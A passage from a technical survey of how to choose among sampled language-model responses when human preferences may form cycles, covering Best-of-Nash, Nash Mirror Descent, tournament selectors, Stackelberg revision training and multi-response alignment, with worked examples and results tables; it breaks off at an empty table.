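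However, Best-of-Nash can only choose among the responses that were sampled. With four samples from three equally likely responses, all three appear only 44% of the time. When one is missing, the other two can't form a cycle, so Best-of-Nash always returns the winner of that pair. Averaged over all possible samples, the resulting policy is (0.356, 0.356, 0.289). Its duality gap is 0.028, compared with 0.05 for μ. With 16 samples, the chance of missing a response falls below 0.5%, and the gap is practically zero.

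### Nash Mirror Descent

Nash Mirror Descent replaces the linear program with repeated updates to two policies over the N responses, π and π′. Both start uniform. At each step, the algorithm computes every response's win probability against the current π, written r_t(y), and then updates both policies. Up to normalizing constants,

log π′_{t+1}(y) = log π′_t(y) + r_t(y)/β

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π′_{t+1}(y) + r_t(y)/β.

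The policy π′ accumulates the win probabilities from all rounds so far. The policy π counts those from the latest round twice, using them as a forecast of the next round. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the average of π_1 to π_T.

Combining the updates for two successive rounds eliminates π′:

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + (1/β) · [ 2r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y) ].

This is the optimistic update from the training methods, with η = 1/β. A developer who trains a network can only approximate it, but here a policy is a list of 64 numbers, so a program can carry out the update exactly and average all the past policies with very little computation.

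Hosseini and colleagues call β a regularization parameter, but it only sets the step size. Unlike τ in the penalized game, it doesn't change which equilibrium the algorithm approaches. That probably explains why they found nearly the same win rate for every β they tried on one dataset. Their convergence proof requires β to be at least 2, although the main experiments use 1. The proof extends to β = 1 if one step uses the fact that a preference probability differs from 1/2 by at most 1/2.

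With β = 2, they prove that after (2 log N + 1/2)/δ updates, no sampled response has a predicted probability above 1/2 + δ of beating the average policy. For N = 64 responses and δ = 0.01, that is 882 updates.

### Computing time after the comparisons

Both algorithms need the same N samples and the same N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, and differ only in the computation that follows. The usual solvers for Best-of-Nash's linear program take time proportional to N^3.5, times a factor for precision. Nash Mirror Descent needs about N² multiplications per update, and the number of updates grows with log N. Going from 64 to 256 responses therefore multiplies the time by 128 for Best-of-Nash and by about 21 for Nash Mirror Descent. In Hosseini and colleagues' timings, Best-of-Nash slowed rapidly as N grew, while Nash Mirror Descent hardly slowed.

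At N = 64, though, this saving is tiny compared with the computation the comparisons require. The 882 updates take about 3.6 million multiplications. A preference model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so one comparison of 500 tokens takes about 8 trillion operations, and 64 responses require 2,016 comparisons. A developer who wants faster selection would gain more by reducing the number of comparisons.

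### The guarantee and its proof

Hosseini and colleagues bound the duality gap under people's true preferences, which the algorithm never sees. The bound depends on two quantities. The preference error e is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true win probabilities, over pairs of responses drawn from μ. Universal coverage is

C = max over π of Σ π(y) · [ π(y)/μ(y) ],

the largest factor by which any policy can, on average, make its own responses more likely than they were under μ. If N is at least 4C · log(2/e), then

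gap(Best-of-Nash) ≤ 3eC and gap(Nash Mirror Descent) ≤ 5eC.

The proof considers y*, the response that people would most often prefer to the computed policy's responses. Suppose that y* is in the sample. The preference model predicts that y* wins at most half the time, because the computed policy is an equilibrium under the model's predictions. The true win probability of y* can therefore exceed 1/2 by at most the model's error on this contest. The quantity e measures the model's typical error on pairs from μ, but the contest may involve pairs that μ rarely produces. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing from μ to the two policies in the contest multiplies the error by at most √C for each policy, so the true win probability of y* is at most 1/2 + eC.

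The other possibility is that y* is missing from the sample. Every response has a probability of at least 1/C on each draw, so a large enough sample will almost certainly contain it. With the required N, this case adds at most e²C/2 to the opponent's win probability. The gap is twice the win probability, minus one, so it is at most 2eC + e²C, which is at most 3eC. Nash Mirror Descent stops slightly short of the equilibrium. With the number of updates that the theorem sets, this adds at most another eC to the win probability, which raises the bound on the gap from 3eC to 5eC.

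### Ten responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has ten possible responses, each with probability 0.1 under μ, and the preference error is 0.01, or one percentage point. Universal coverage is then 10, and N must be at least 4 × 10 × log 200, which rounds up to 212. Best-of-Nash guarantees a gap of at most 0.3, so the best opponent wins at most 65% of the time. Nash Mirror Descent guarantees a gap of at most 0.5 after 113 updates, so the best opponent wins at most 75% of the time.

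In 212 draws, each of the ten responses appears about 21 times on average, and the chance that any is missing is about two in a billion. So in practice the theorem applies to a developer who already has every possible response and an imperfect table of comparisons. The requirement on N is also conservative, since 64 draws would include all ten responses about 99% of the time.

An error of one percentage point is very small for a learned model. Even the Bradley-Terry model that Pukdee and colleagues fitted to ideal synthetic data was off by 2.8 points on average. With that error, the bound for ten responses is 0.84. At 3.3 points the bound reaches 1, so every policy satisfies it.

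Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In the ten-response example, suppose that the preference model predicts that y1 beats each of the other nine 53.5% of the time, and that those nine tie with each other. Suppose also that these predictions are right for two populations, except the one for y1 against y2. In population A, people prefer y1 to y2 60.6% of the time. In population B, they prefer y2 to y1 53.5% of the time. The preference error is 0.01 for both. An algorithm that uses only the predictions must return y1 with the same probability p for both populations, so its gap is at least 0.071 × (1 − p) in population A and 0.071 × p in population B. The larger of these bounds is smallest when p = 1/2, which still leaves a gap of at least 0.035 in one of the populations.

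In general this lower bound is eC/(2√2), about 8.5 times smaller than the guarantee for Best-of-Nash. Both grow in proportion to eC, so Hosseini and colleagues call their algorithms optimal. The argument for the lower bound does not assume that the algorithm selects among samples, so it also applies to a developer who trains a policy on the same preference model and collects no new human comparisons.

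### Why the guarantee doesn't reach free text

Universal coverage has a simpler form. For a policy that always returns the response y, the sum in its definition is 1/μ(y). Any other policy's sum is a weighted average of the ratios π(y)/μ(y), and none of these can exceed one over the smallest probability in μ. So

C = 1 / (the probability of the least likely response).

If a language model can produce even one response with a probability of one in a million, C is at least a million. With an error of 0.01, the theorem then requires at least 21 million samples and guarantees only that the gap is at most 30,000, when no gap can exceed 1. Almost any complete paragraph is far less likely than one in a million. Going the other way, 64 samples at the same error satisfy the theorem's condition only if C is about 3 or less, which means a prompt with at most three possible responses. (The corresponding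 bound for scalar rewards depends on a milder measure of coverage.)

For free text at N = 64, we can still prove a weaker result, which bounds the chance that the preference model favors one more response from μ over the policy Best-of-Nash has computed. All 65 responses come from the same distribution, so the extra one is equally likely to be any of them. Leaving exact ties aside, the preference model can favor it over the computed policy only if the equilibrium of all 65 would give it a positive probability. If that equilibrium always returns a single response, the chance is at most 1 in 65, or about 1.5%. If it mixes three responses, the chance is at most 3 in 65. So Best-of-Nash with 64 samples is hard to beat with another sample from the same model, as long as the preference model is the judge. The result doesn't protect against the preference model's errors, or against an opponent that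 writes better responses than μ does.

### Results on three datasets

Hosseini and colleagues tested both algorithms on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. In the main experiment, they drew 64 responses per prompt from LLaMA3-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and used LLaMA3-PM to compare them. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged each selected response against the dataset's reference answer. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a win or a loss only when the two verdicts agreed, and a draw otherwise. The table gives expected win rates.

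| Dataset | Task | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | summarizing posts | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | general helpfulness | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | following instructions | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

The gains of 23 to 25 points on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback are too large to be luck. With only 100 prompts, the standard error of each win rate could be almost 5 points, so the gain of about 10 points on TLDR is less certain. The base model and the selectors answered the same prompts, which should make the comparison more precise, but the paper doesn't report a paired test.

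Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent differ by at most 2.1 points, well within the noise. Hosseini and colleagues say this is consistent with their theorems. A more direct explanation is that both algorithms solve the same game on the same samples, so they should return nearly the same policy whether or not the theorems apply.

On TLDR, the win rate of Best-of-Nash rose steadily from 62.9% with one sample to 73.5% with 64. Hosseini and colleagues take this as confirmation that more samples bring the policy closer to the Nash equilibrium, but the experiment measures wins against one fixed reference answer, whereas the duality gap depends on the strongest possible opponent. Any reasonable selection method would also improve with more samples.

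On TLDR, responses selected with PairRM won about as often as those selected with LLaMA3-PM, which has 20 times as many parameters. The choice of base model mattered more. Mistral-Instruct did better than LLaMA3-SFT, and the much smaller Gemma-SFT was clearly last. For short summaries, at least, a developer could apparently use the smaller preference model and cut the compute needed for comparisons by about 95%.

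### Finding a winner with fewer comparisons

If one response beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), a program can find it without comparing every pair. The program compares the first two responses, then compares the winner with the next response, and so on through the list. With 64 responses this takes 63 comparisons. The Condorcet winner wins every comparison it is in, so it is always the response left at the end.

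That assumes one comparison settles which response is better. If each comparison is a single noisy vote, from a person or from a language model that sometimes changes its verdict, the program has to repeat it. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) analyzes an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round it picks a response that is probably close to the best, eliminates those that clearly lose to it, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The expected number of votes needed to eliminate a response is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the probability that the best response beats it, minus one half. A response that loses to the best one 55% of the time therefore takes about four times as many votes to eliminate as one that loses 60% of the time.

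A knockout tournament also takes 63 comparisons for 64 responses, but it finishes in six rounds, and the comparisons within a round can all run at the same time. It too always finds a Condorcet winner if each comparison is decisive.

Neither method handles a cycle well. In the three-response example, whichever response comes last in the sequence wins, because it always beats the winner of the other two. If the order is random, each response wins a third of the time. The duality gap is 0.05, the same as for picking a response at random.

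After a knockout among 64 responses, 57 more comparisons can show whether the full table is needed. The winner has already beaten six opponents, and comparing it with the other 57 brings the total to 120 comparisons. If it beats them all, it is the Condorcet winner, and Best-of-Nash would have returned the same response after 2,016 comparisons. The program needs to fill in the rest of the table only if the winner loses one of these comparisons.

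### What tournaments can guarantee

Tournament theory usually assumes that each response is either correct or incorrect, which is a simpler problem than general preferences. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyze a knockout under two assumptions. The model must sometimes produce a correct response, and when a correct response meets an incorrect one, the judge must favor the correct one with probability q above one half. If a fraction p of the responses in one round are correct, then the fraction in the next round is at least

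p + (2q − 1) · p(1 − p).

The formula follows from counting pairs. A pair with two correct responses always advances a correct response, and a mixed pair advances the correct one with probability q. If 20% of the samples are correct and q is 0.7, successive rounds raise that fraction to 26%, 34%, 43%, 53%, 63% and 72%. A tournament of 64 samples therefore returns a correct response at least 72% of the time. With 1,024 samples, the figure is 94%.

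Repeating each comparison and taking a majority vote improves these odds, but only if the judge's mistakes vary from one repetition to the next. If the judge consistently favors a particular wrong answer, repetition makes the mistake more certain. Chen and colleagues therefore also analyze a league, in which each response is compared with several others chosen at random and the one with the highest average win rate is selected. A league can tolerate consistent mistakes on some pairs, but its guarantee is weak for small samples. With 64 responses, the guarantee is uninformative unless some correct responses have average win rates more than 78 percentage points above those of every incorrect one.

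In a round-robin tournament, every response is compared with every other, and the one with the most wins is selected. *Joint Consistency* (2026) lists a rule of this kind as Copeland's. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, prove that it selects a good response, provided the sample contains one and the comparison model judges every pair of one good and one bad response correctly. If the sample contains B bad responses, each good response wins at least B times. A bad response can beat only the other bad ones, so it wins at most B − 1 times. These bounds hold however the model judges two good responses or two bad ones.

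Their theorem also covers how the model learns to compare, but under strict conditions. If a fifth of the samples are good and the developer wants to fail at most 5% of the time, 19 samples and 171 comparisons are enough. But the proof allows no mistakes anywhere in the tournament, so it requires that fewer than one in 6,840 random pairs contain one good and one bad sample that the model misjudges.

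Hanneke and colleagues also give an example in which comparing responses is easier than labeling them. The possible responses to each prompt are numbered, and those up to some cutoff are good and the rest are bad. The cutoff changes unpredictably from prompt to prompt, so a model that labels each response good or bad has to guess it every time. A model that compares two responses can always safely choose the lower number. The example is a good argument for relative judgments, but not for pairwise models over scalar rewards, since a score that falls as the number rises would work equally well. Hanneke and colleagues leave the question of real-valued rewards open.

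### Between a knockout and a full table

Some recent selectors compare each response with only a few others. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) pairs each response with four random opponents and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The scores adjust for which opponents a response happened to face, because a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. This takes 128 comparisons for 64 responses, but using Bradley-Terry scores again assumes that the responses have a single ranking.

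*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a pivot tournament. It first arranges the responses in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbors. Each response appears first in one comparison and second in the other, so that a judge's bias toward either position cancels out. The few responses with the best results become pivots, and the others are then compared only with the pivots. In tests on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, accuracy rose with the number of pivots.

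With 64 responses and two pivots, this tournament compares about 190 pairs, but each pair can require several evaluations. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) runs the same tournament and evaluates each pair four times on each of three criteria. With 64 responses, this would take about 2,270 evaluations, more than the 2,016 that Best-of-Nash needs when it evaluates each pair once.

| Selector | Pairs compared, N = 64 | Rounds in sequence | What it returns when there is a cycle |
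|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-Nash, Nash Mirror Descent | 2,016 | 1 | a draw from the equilibrium mixture |
| Round-robin, most wins | 2,016 | 1 | the response with the most wins |
| Sequential comparison | 63 | 63 | depends on the order |
| Knockout | 63 | 6 | depends on the bracket |
| Four random opponents | 128 | 1 | the highest Bradley-Terry score |
| Two pivots | about 190 | 2 | the highest average preference |

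### Tournament results in 2026

Guan and Du tested knockout tournaments among eight responses. Several language models judge each match, each on a separate criterion such as logical soundness or factual accuracy, and the majority decides. Every judge sees the pair in both orders. The table shows accuracy in percent when GPT-5.2 generates the responses and GPT-5-mini judges them. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, HLE is a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

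| How the response was selected | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
| Scalar reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 |
| Separate criteria, each response judged alone | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
| Knockout, one general question asked five times | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 |
| Knockout with separate criteria | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |

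The knockout with separate criteria did best on all four tasks. With the same criteria, comparing responses beat judging each one alone by 2 to 8 points, a statistically significant difference on every task except HMMT. But a knockout based on a general question about which solution was better did little better than the reward model, and worse than judging each response alone on separate criteria. The pairwise format helped, but splitting the judgment into criteria helped more on AIME, HMMT and chess.

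The tournament's structure had little effect. On the chess task, a single knockout scored 70.0%, a Swiss tournament 70.3% and a double-elimination tournament 72.3%, but double elimination needs about twice as many matches as a single knockout. The single knockout's score ranged from 68.7% to 71.3% across five random brackets, so the double-elimination score is only slightly outside the variation due to chance.

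Two measurements help explain this. A majority of judges favored the correct response in 78% to 92% of mixed matches. That is far below what the round-robin theorem requires, but Guan and Du note that most problems had several correct responses in the bracket, so one upset rarely decided the outcome. Individual judges' preferences were also free of cycles in 89% to 98% of triples, compared with 75% for coin tosses. But these tasks mostly have a right answer, and Guan and Du did not test summarization or long-form writing, where people's preferences seem more likely to conflict.

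Selection also lets users change what counts as better without retraining anything. Guan and Du added a judge that favored concise solutions and gave it three votes. This shortened the selected AIME solutions by 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% for GPT-5.2, without generating new responses. Across both mathematics benchmarks and every weight they tried, the number of correct answers fell by at most three.

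## The case for combining training with several responses at inference

Selection helps only if the samples differ in useful ways, and preference training often makes a model's responses more alike. A model trained to give the best single response can leave little to choose from when several are sampled. Some researchers argue that developers should train a model for the way they will sample from it. For example, training should include the revision step if users will receive a revised draft, and should reward responses that work well as a set if users will choose from five.

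### A leader and a follower

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model to revise. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. A policy π, the Leader, answers the prompt. Another policy ω, the Follower, reads the prompt and the Leader's answer, then writes a response of its own. Each player earns the probability that people prefer its response. Without penalties, the Leader's equilibrium policy is

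π* = arg max over π of ( average over y from π of [ min over y′ of P(y ≻ y′) ] ).

The Follower gives the response most likely to be preferred over the Leader's, and the Leader gives the response most likely to be preferred over the Follower's best reply. In the Nash game, a player randomizes among responses because the opponent can't see which one it will give. In this game, the Follower sees the Leader's response before replying, so the Leader gains nothing by randomizing.

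With KL penalties of weight τ on both players, the solution has a closed form. Write ω_ref for the Follower's reference policy. Then

ω(y′ | y) = ω_ref(y′ | y) · exp( P(y′ ≻ y)/τ ) / Z(y), and π(y) ∝ μ(y) / Z(y),

where Z(y) is the total that makes the Follower's probabilities sum to one. Z(y) is large when the Follower's reference policy often produces responses that beat y, so the Leader avoids such answers. Computing the regularized Nash policy takes repeated updates because that policy is the best reply to itself. The Stackelberg solution takes one pass for the Follower and one for the Leader.

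In the three-response example, y1 wins 38.3% of the time against its strongest opponent, while y2 and y3 each win 30.8% against theirs. The unpenalized Leader therefore always answers with y1, and the Follower replies with y2.

| Policy | y1 | y2 | y3 | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash policy | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.233 | 0 |
| Leader | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.233 |
| Follower's reply to that Leader | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.383 |
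| Regularized Nash policy, τ = 0.1 | 0.403 | 0.313 | 0.284 | 0.036 |
| Leader, τ = 0.1 | 0.479 | 0.258 | 0.263 | 0.041 |

(The proof in the paper leaves the Follower's penalty out of the Leader's payoff, which would raise the last row's 0.479 to 0.524. The solution is unique either way.)

People prefer the Follower's reply to the Leader's answer, y1, 61.7% of the time, but the reply has the larger duality gap because y3 beats it 69.2% of the time. When preferences form a cycle, a revision can beat the draft without being harder to beat. Another revision would give y3, and the one after that would return to y1.

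Pásztor and colleagues see this movement around the cycle as an advantage when a user can reject a response and ask for another. Suppose three equal groups of users rank A, B and C so that the majority preference is cyclic. The Nash policy gives each response probability 1/3, so a user's favorite appears within two independent draws 56% of the time and within three draws 70% of the time. With a Leader and repeated revisions, the figures are 67% and 100%. But drawing from the Nash policy without repeats would also give 67% and 100%, so the whole advantage in this example comes from avoiding repeats. Avoiding them is harder with a language model, which can word the same answer in many ways.

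### What the follower learned

In the practical algorithm, StackelbergGDA, one network acts as both Leader and Follower. For the Follower role, it receives the Leader's response as an earlier turn of the conversation, with an instruction to improve it. Each training step draws one response for each role and compares them. A parameter κ sets how much more weight the Follower's update gets than the Leader's. For policies stored as tables, known results guarantee that the average policy converges, but not that the last one does.

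Pásztor and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on prompts from HelpSteer2. Annotators had rated that dataset's responses on five attributes, so the researchers trained one reward model per attribute and combined their votes on each pair of responses. Shorter and simpler responses counted as better on two of the attributes. The researchers also trained separate models with Nash-MD-PG and RLOO, a policy-gradient method that maximizes a scalar reward. The table shows how often the five-way vote favored each row's responses.

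| Response | Against the base model | Against RLOO | Against Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower, revising the Leader's response | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Follower, revising the response it is compared with | 80.3% | 66.5% | 60.0% |

The last row shows that the Follower could improve responses from models other than its own Leader. Pásztor and colleagues describe this as transfer across model families, but all the models in this test started from Qwen2.5-0.5B.

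In the last two rows, the Follower beat Nash-MD-PG's responses 60.0% of the time when it was given them and 59.4% when it was given the Leader's instead. It seems to have learned to write better second drafts in general, with little tailoring to the draft it is given, even though its advantage should in theory come from seeing the response it has to beat. Training for revision still mattered, because the Nash-MD-PG model's revisions of its own responses won only 49.3% of the time.

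The same vote of five reward models supplied the training signal and judged these results, and the reward models were fairly weak. On held-out comparisons, the verbosity model was right 78% of the time and the other four were right between 59% and 65% of the time. With larger Qwen models, the Follower no longer had an advantage over Nash-MD-PG. It won 51.1% of comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters and 49.3% at 3 billion, although it had to generate two responses for each answer and Nash-MD-PG only one.

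The largest experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the Tulu 3 project had fine-tuned on demonstrations. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the comparisons. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a raw win rate and one adjusted for response length. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | IFEval |
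|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| Trained with DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

Pásztor and colleagues report substantially higher AlpacaEval win rates than DPO's, but only in the adjusted figures. The Follower was also less reliable than the starting model at following checkable instructions. Most of that loss probably comes from the revision format, because the starting model's score fell to 59.9% when it acted as the Follower without training.

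### Several responses and a user who chooses

A developer can also show all the samples and let the user pick. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study how well a policy can do by drawing k independent responses. The set succeeds against a rival response if a randomly chosen user likes any of the k responses at least as much as the rival. The policy's guarantee is its lowest probability of success against any rival.

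For k = 1, a Nash policy guarantees one half. Cai and Zheng prove that the best guarantee that holds for every population is k/(k + 1), which is 67% for two responses, 83% for five and 90% for nine. No policy can guarantee more, because some populations have no consensus. Suppose that each user ranks a very large number of responses in random order. A rival not among the k responses is then the user's favorite of the k + 1 with probability 1/(k + 1), so the user prefers one of the k responses with probability k/(k + 1).

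The proof that some policy achieves this rate uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits one response and wins if a random user strictly prefers it to all the others. Because the rules are the same for every player, the game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy. At most one player can win each round, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). No player can gain by switching to another response, so the probability that any rival response beats k draws from the policy is also at most 1/(k + 1). The k draws therefore succeed with probability at least k/(k + 1).

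A player here scores only by beating all the others at once, so a copy of another player's response scores nothing, and players have a reason to offer something different. In Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization, by contrast, a player's score is its average win rate.

### When another sample adds nothing

Suppose that 60% of users prefer response A and 40% prefer B. The Nash policy always returns A, so however many samples we draw, they are all copies of A and the set succeeds against B 60% of the time. Cai and Zheng use a similar case, with a majority just above one half, to prove that repeated sampling from a Nash policy can't guarantee a success rate much above 50%.

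The three-player game gives a better policy for drawing two responses. Let p be the probability that the policy submits A. A player who submits A wins when the user prefers A and both others submit B, which has probability 0.6(1 − p)². A player who submits B wins with probability 0.4p². These probabilities are equal at equilibrium, where p is 0.551 and both are 0.121. Two draws from this policy therefore succeed at least 87.9% of the time.

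That figure counts a set as a success if it contains the rival response itself. If such ties are instead settled by choosing at random among the identical copies, the best possible guarantee is exactly 67%, which a policy achieves by returning A 80% of the time. Diversity still helps, but the improvement over the Nash policy's 60% falls from 28 percentage points to 7.

The example also assumes that a user judges every copy of A identically. Cai and Zheng's results extend to the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry to larger sets and adds separate random noise to the user's judgment of each copy, so two copies of A have two chances to please the user. This makes little sense for exact copies, but it may describe two differently worded versions of the same answer.

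### Who makes the choice

In Best-of-Nash, a preference model chooses among existing responses according to the preferences of the whole population. A Follower writes a new response to replace the Leader's instead of choosing between existing ones. In Cai and Zheng's setting, the user chooses according to their own taste. The 60/40 example shows how much these differences matter. Each cell gives the share of users who end up with the response they prefer.

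| How the final response is chosen | Nash policy (always A) | Diverse policy (A 55.1%, B 44.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no choice | 60.0% | 51.0% |
| Two samples, a population preference model picks | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| Two samples, the user picks | 60.0% | 75.8% |

The diverse policy is better only when the user chooses among the responses. Choosing with a population preference model selects A whenever A is among them, which discards the diversity that training preserved. An unpenalized Leader and Follower would do no better than the Nash policy here, because the Leader and Follower would both always answer A. They reach different groups of users when preferences form a cycle, but not when one response has a steady majority.

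Reading many responses takes time, so Cai and Zheng suggest that a small auxiliary model could use a user's features and past interactions to predict which response they would choose. They warn that this model will make mistakes, and their guarantee covers the set of responses, not the model's pick from it.

Pásztor and colleagues ran an experiment close to this setting. They treated each HelpSteer2 attribute as a user and used that attribute's reward model to pick the best of N responses. They compared each trained model with the base model, using the same number of samples for both, and the table gives the average over the five attributes.

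| Trained model | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.4% | 46.4% | 40.3% | 33.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.6% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| StackelbergGDA, one answer and then revisions | 73.8% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 76.5% |

RLOO had collapsed to a stock apology about being unable to discuss politics, so extra samples helped the base model but not RLOO. Nash-MD-PG didn't collapse, and its steady results mean it gained about as much from extra samples as the base model did. Cai and Zheng's worst case therefore didn't occur here, perhaps because the KL penalty and incomplete training kept Nash-MD-PG's responses varied.

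StackelbergGDA improved with the first revision, but later revisions did not increase its average lead. When the number of samples increased from one to five, its win rate rose from 69.2% to 79.1% on helpfulness but fell from 71.4% to 59.2% on complexity. The experiment used the same reward model to select responses and to evaluate them, so the selector was perfect by construction.

### Training on groups of responses

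A developer training a policy for k samples has to reward each response for what it adds to a group. Cai and Zheng's method sets a response's reward to k times the win rate of a group made up of that response and k − 1 others from the same policy. In the 60/40 example, adding B to a group that already contains A wins over new users, but adding another A doesn't.

If the opponent also draws several responses, ℓ of them independently from a fixed policy, the best guarantee is k/(k + ℓ). Cai and Zheng prove that the resulting two-player problem has the structure COMAL needs. COMAL's last policy therefore converges to a solution when updates are exact, and the developer has to maintain only one sequence of policies. With ℓ = 1, this gives the policy for the original problem of k responses against one. For direct self-play in the (k + 1)-player game, they can guarantee a result only by storing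 past policies and drawing each set of k responses from one of them. They leave experiments on language models to future work, so the benefit for real users is still a prediction.

### Distilling selected responses into the model

Selection at inference makes every answer more expensive. A developer can instead generate and select responses during training, then fine-tune the model to produce the selected ones on its first attempt. This is distillation. Suppose that we draw two responses from π_t, keep the winner of one comparison and fit the next policy to the winners exactly. Then

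π_{t+1}(y) = 2 · π_t(y) · P(y ≻ π_t).

The factor of 2 appears because y can be either of the two draws. On the logarithmic scale, the update adds log P(y ≻ π_t), whereas mirror descent adds η · P(y ≻ π_t). Repeated distillation is therefore a form of self-play and has the same problem with cycles. In the three-response example, one circuit near the equilibrium takes about 34 rounds and ends about 78% farther from the equilibrium than it began.

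*Faster WIND* (2024) studies this connection for iterated Best-of-N distillation. It treats the procedure as a way of solving a game and relates it to a self-play problem called win rate dominance. It also develops a faster algorithm whose last policy converges linearly when policy updates are exact.

The result of repeated distillation depends on the selector. If the selector always picks the response that a reward model scores highest, repeated rounds converge on that response. In the three-response example, this is y1 when the reward model was trained on equal numbers of all three responses. Distilling Best-of-Nash would avoid both the spiral and this mistake. In the same example, one round of exact distillation with 16 samples from a uniform reference policy would bring the model almost exactly to the Nash policy.

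Distillation also reduces the diversity of the responses a user can choose from. In the 60/40 example, if A and B start equally likely and the model is distilled on the winners of pairwise comparisons for ten rounds, the probability of A rises to 89%. The share of users who get their preferred response from one sample rises from 50% to 58%, but the share who find it among two samples falls from 75% to 68%. Distillation therefore helps an application that shows one response but hurts one that shows several.

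### The cost when users see one response

Training a policy to produce several responses somewhat lowers the quality of each one. Cai and Zheng prove that if a policy achieves the best guarantee for k responses and users see only one, that response still succeeds with probability at least 1/(k + 1). For five responses, this lower bound is 17%, compared with the 50% that a Nash policy guarantees.

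The loss should usually be smaller, as in the 60/40 example, where the share of satisfied users falls from 60% to 51%. But a policy can meet the five-response guarantee and still do much worse. Suppose that everyone prefers A to B. A policy that returns A only 31% of the time will include it among five samples 84% of the time, which meets the guarantee, yet a user who sees one response gets B 69% of the time. The equilibrium policy of the six-player game would always return A here, so a developer should aim for that equilibrium and not just the guarantee.

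In the Stackelberg approach, the Leader's performance against Nash-MD-PG depended on the size of the model. The Leader matched Nash-MD-PG with half a billion parameters, but won only 37.7% of their comparisons with 1.5 billion and 36.2% with 3 billion. Some of this gap may be due to unfinished training, since the 3-billion-parameter Leader was still improving when training stopped. The weight on the Follower, κ, also matters. With 1.5 billion parameters, raising κ from 3 to 5 lowered the Leader's win rate against the base model from 77.1% to 72.0%, while the Follower's rose only from 80.3% to 81.8%. With κ = 1, both roles scored about 85%, but the model had learned to answer every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details.

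## Whether an equilibrium improves on a simple score

Developers who train toward a Nash policy or compute one from samples assume that an equilibrium is a better target than the response with the highest average win rate. The two targets are often the same response, in which case averaging win rates is enough. The value of the equilibrium depends on how often they differ and which is better when they do.

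### When the two choices agree

If a response y* is a Condorcet winner, meaning that people prefer it to every other response more than half the time, then the only Nash policy is to return y* every time. Against any policy that sometimes returns something else, y* ties when the policy also returns y* and wins more than half the time otherwise. Overall, y* wins more than half the time, so the other policy can't be an equilibrium.

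The Borda winner, the response with the highest average win probability, may differ from the Condorcet winner, which beats every other response head-to-head. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which two of five people rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats both red and green by three votes to two. But red beats green by five votes to none, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for blue. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of colors would rank red first.

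This result depends on green, even though nobody ranks it first. If we count a color against itself as a tie, red has the highest average only when green makes up more than 20% of the mix of colors in the comparisons. The Nash policy returns blue regardless of the mix.

The majority preferences in this example contain no cycle, since blue beats both rivals and red beats green. But the preferences violate a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if y beats z and z beats w, then y beats w at least as often as y beats z and at least as often as z beats w. Everyone prefers red to green, so the condition would require everyone to prefer blue to green, but only 60% do. When the condition holds, a response that beats another also does at least as well against every third response, so the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner, apart from ties.

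Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this condition. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves a related result for training. If preferences fit Bradley-Terry and nothing restricts the policy, maximizing any increasing function of the win probability against any opponent leads to the same optimum.

The two targets can therefore differ with or without a cycle, but a program has to solve a game only if no response beats all the others.

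### A control with the same preference model

Hosseini and colleagues ran a Borda version of Best-of-N to test how much the equilibrium adds. It uses the same 64 samples per prompt and the same predicted win probabilities as Best-of-Nash, but returns the response with the highest average win probability. The table gives expected win rates.

| Dataset | Borda selection | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
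|---|---|---|---|
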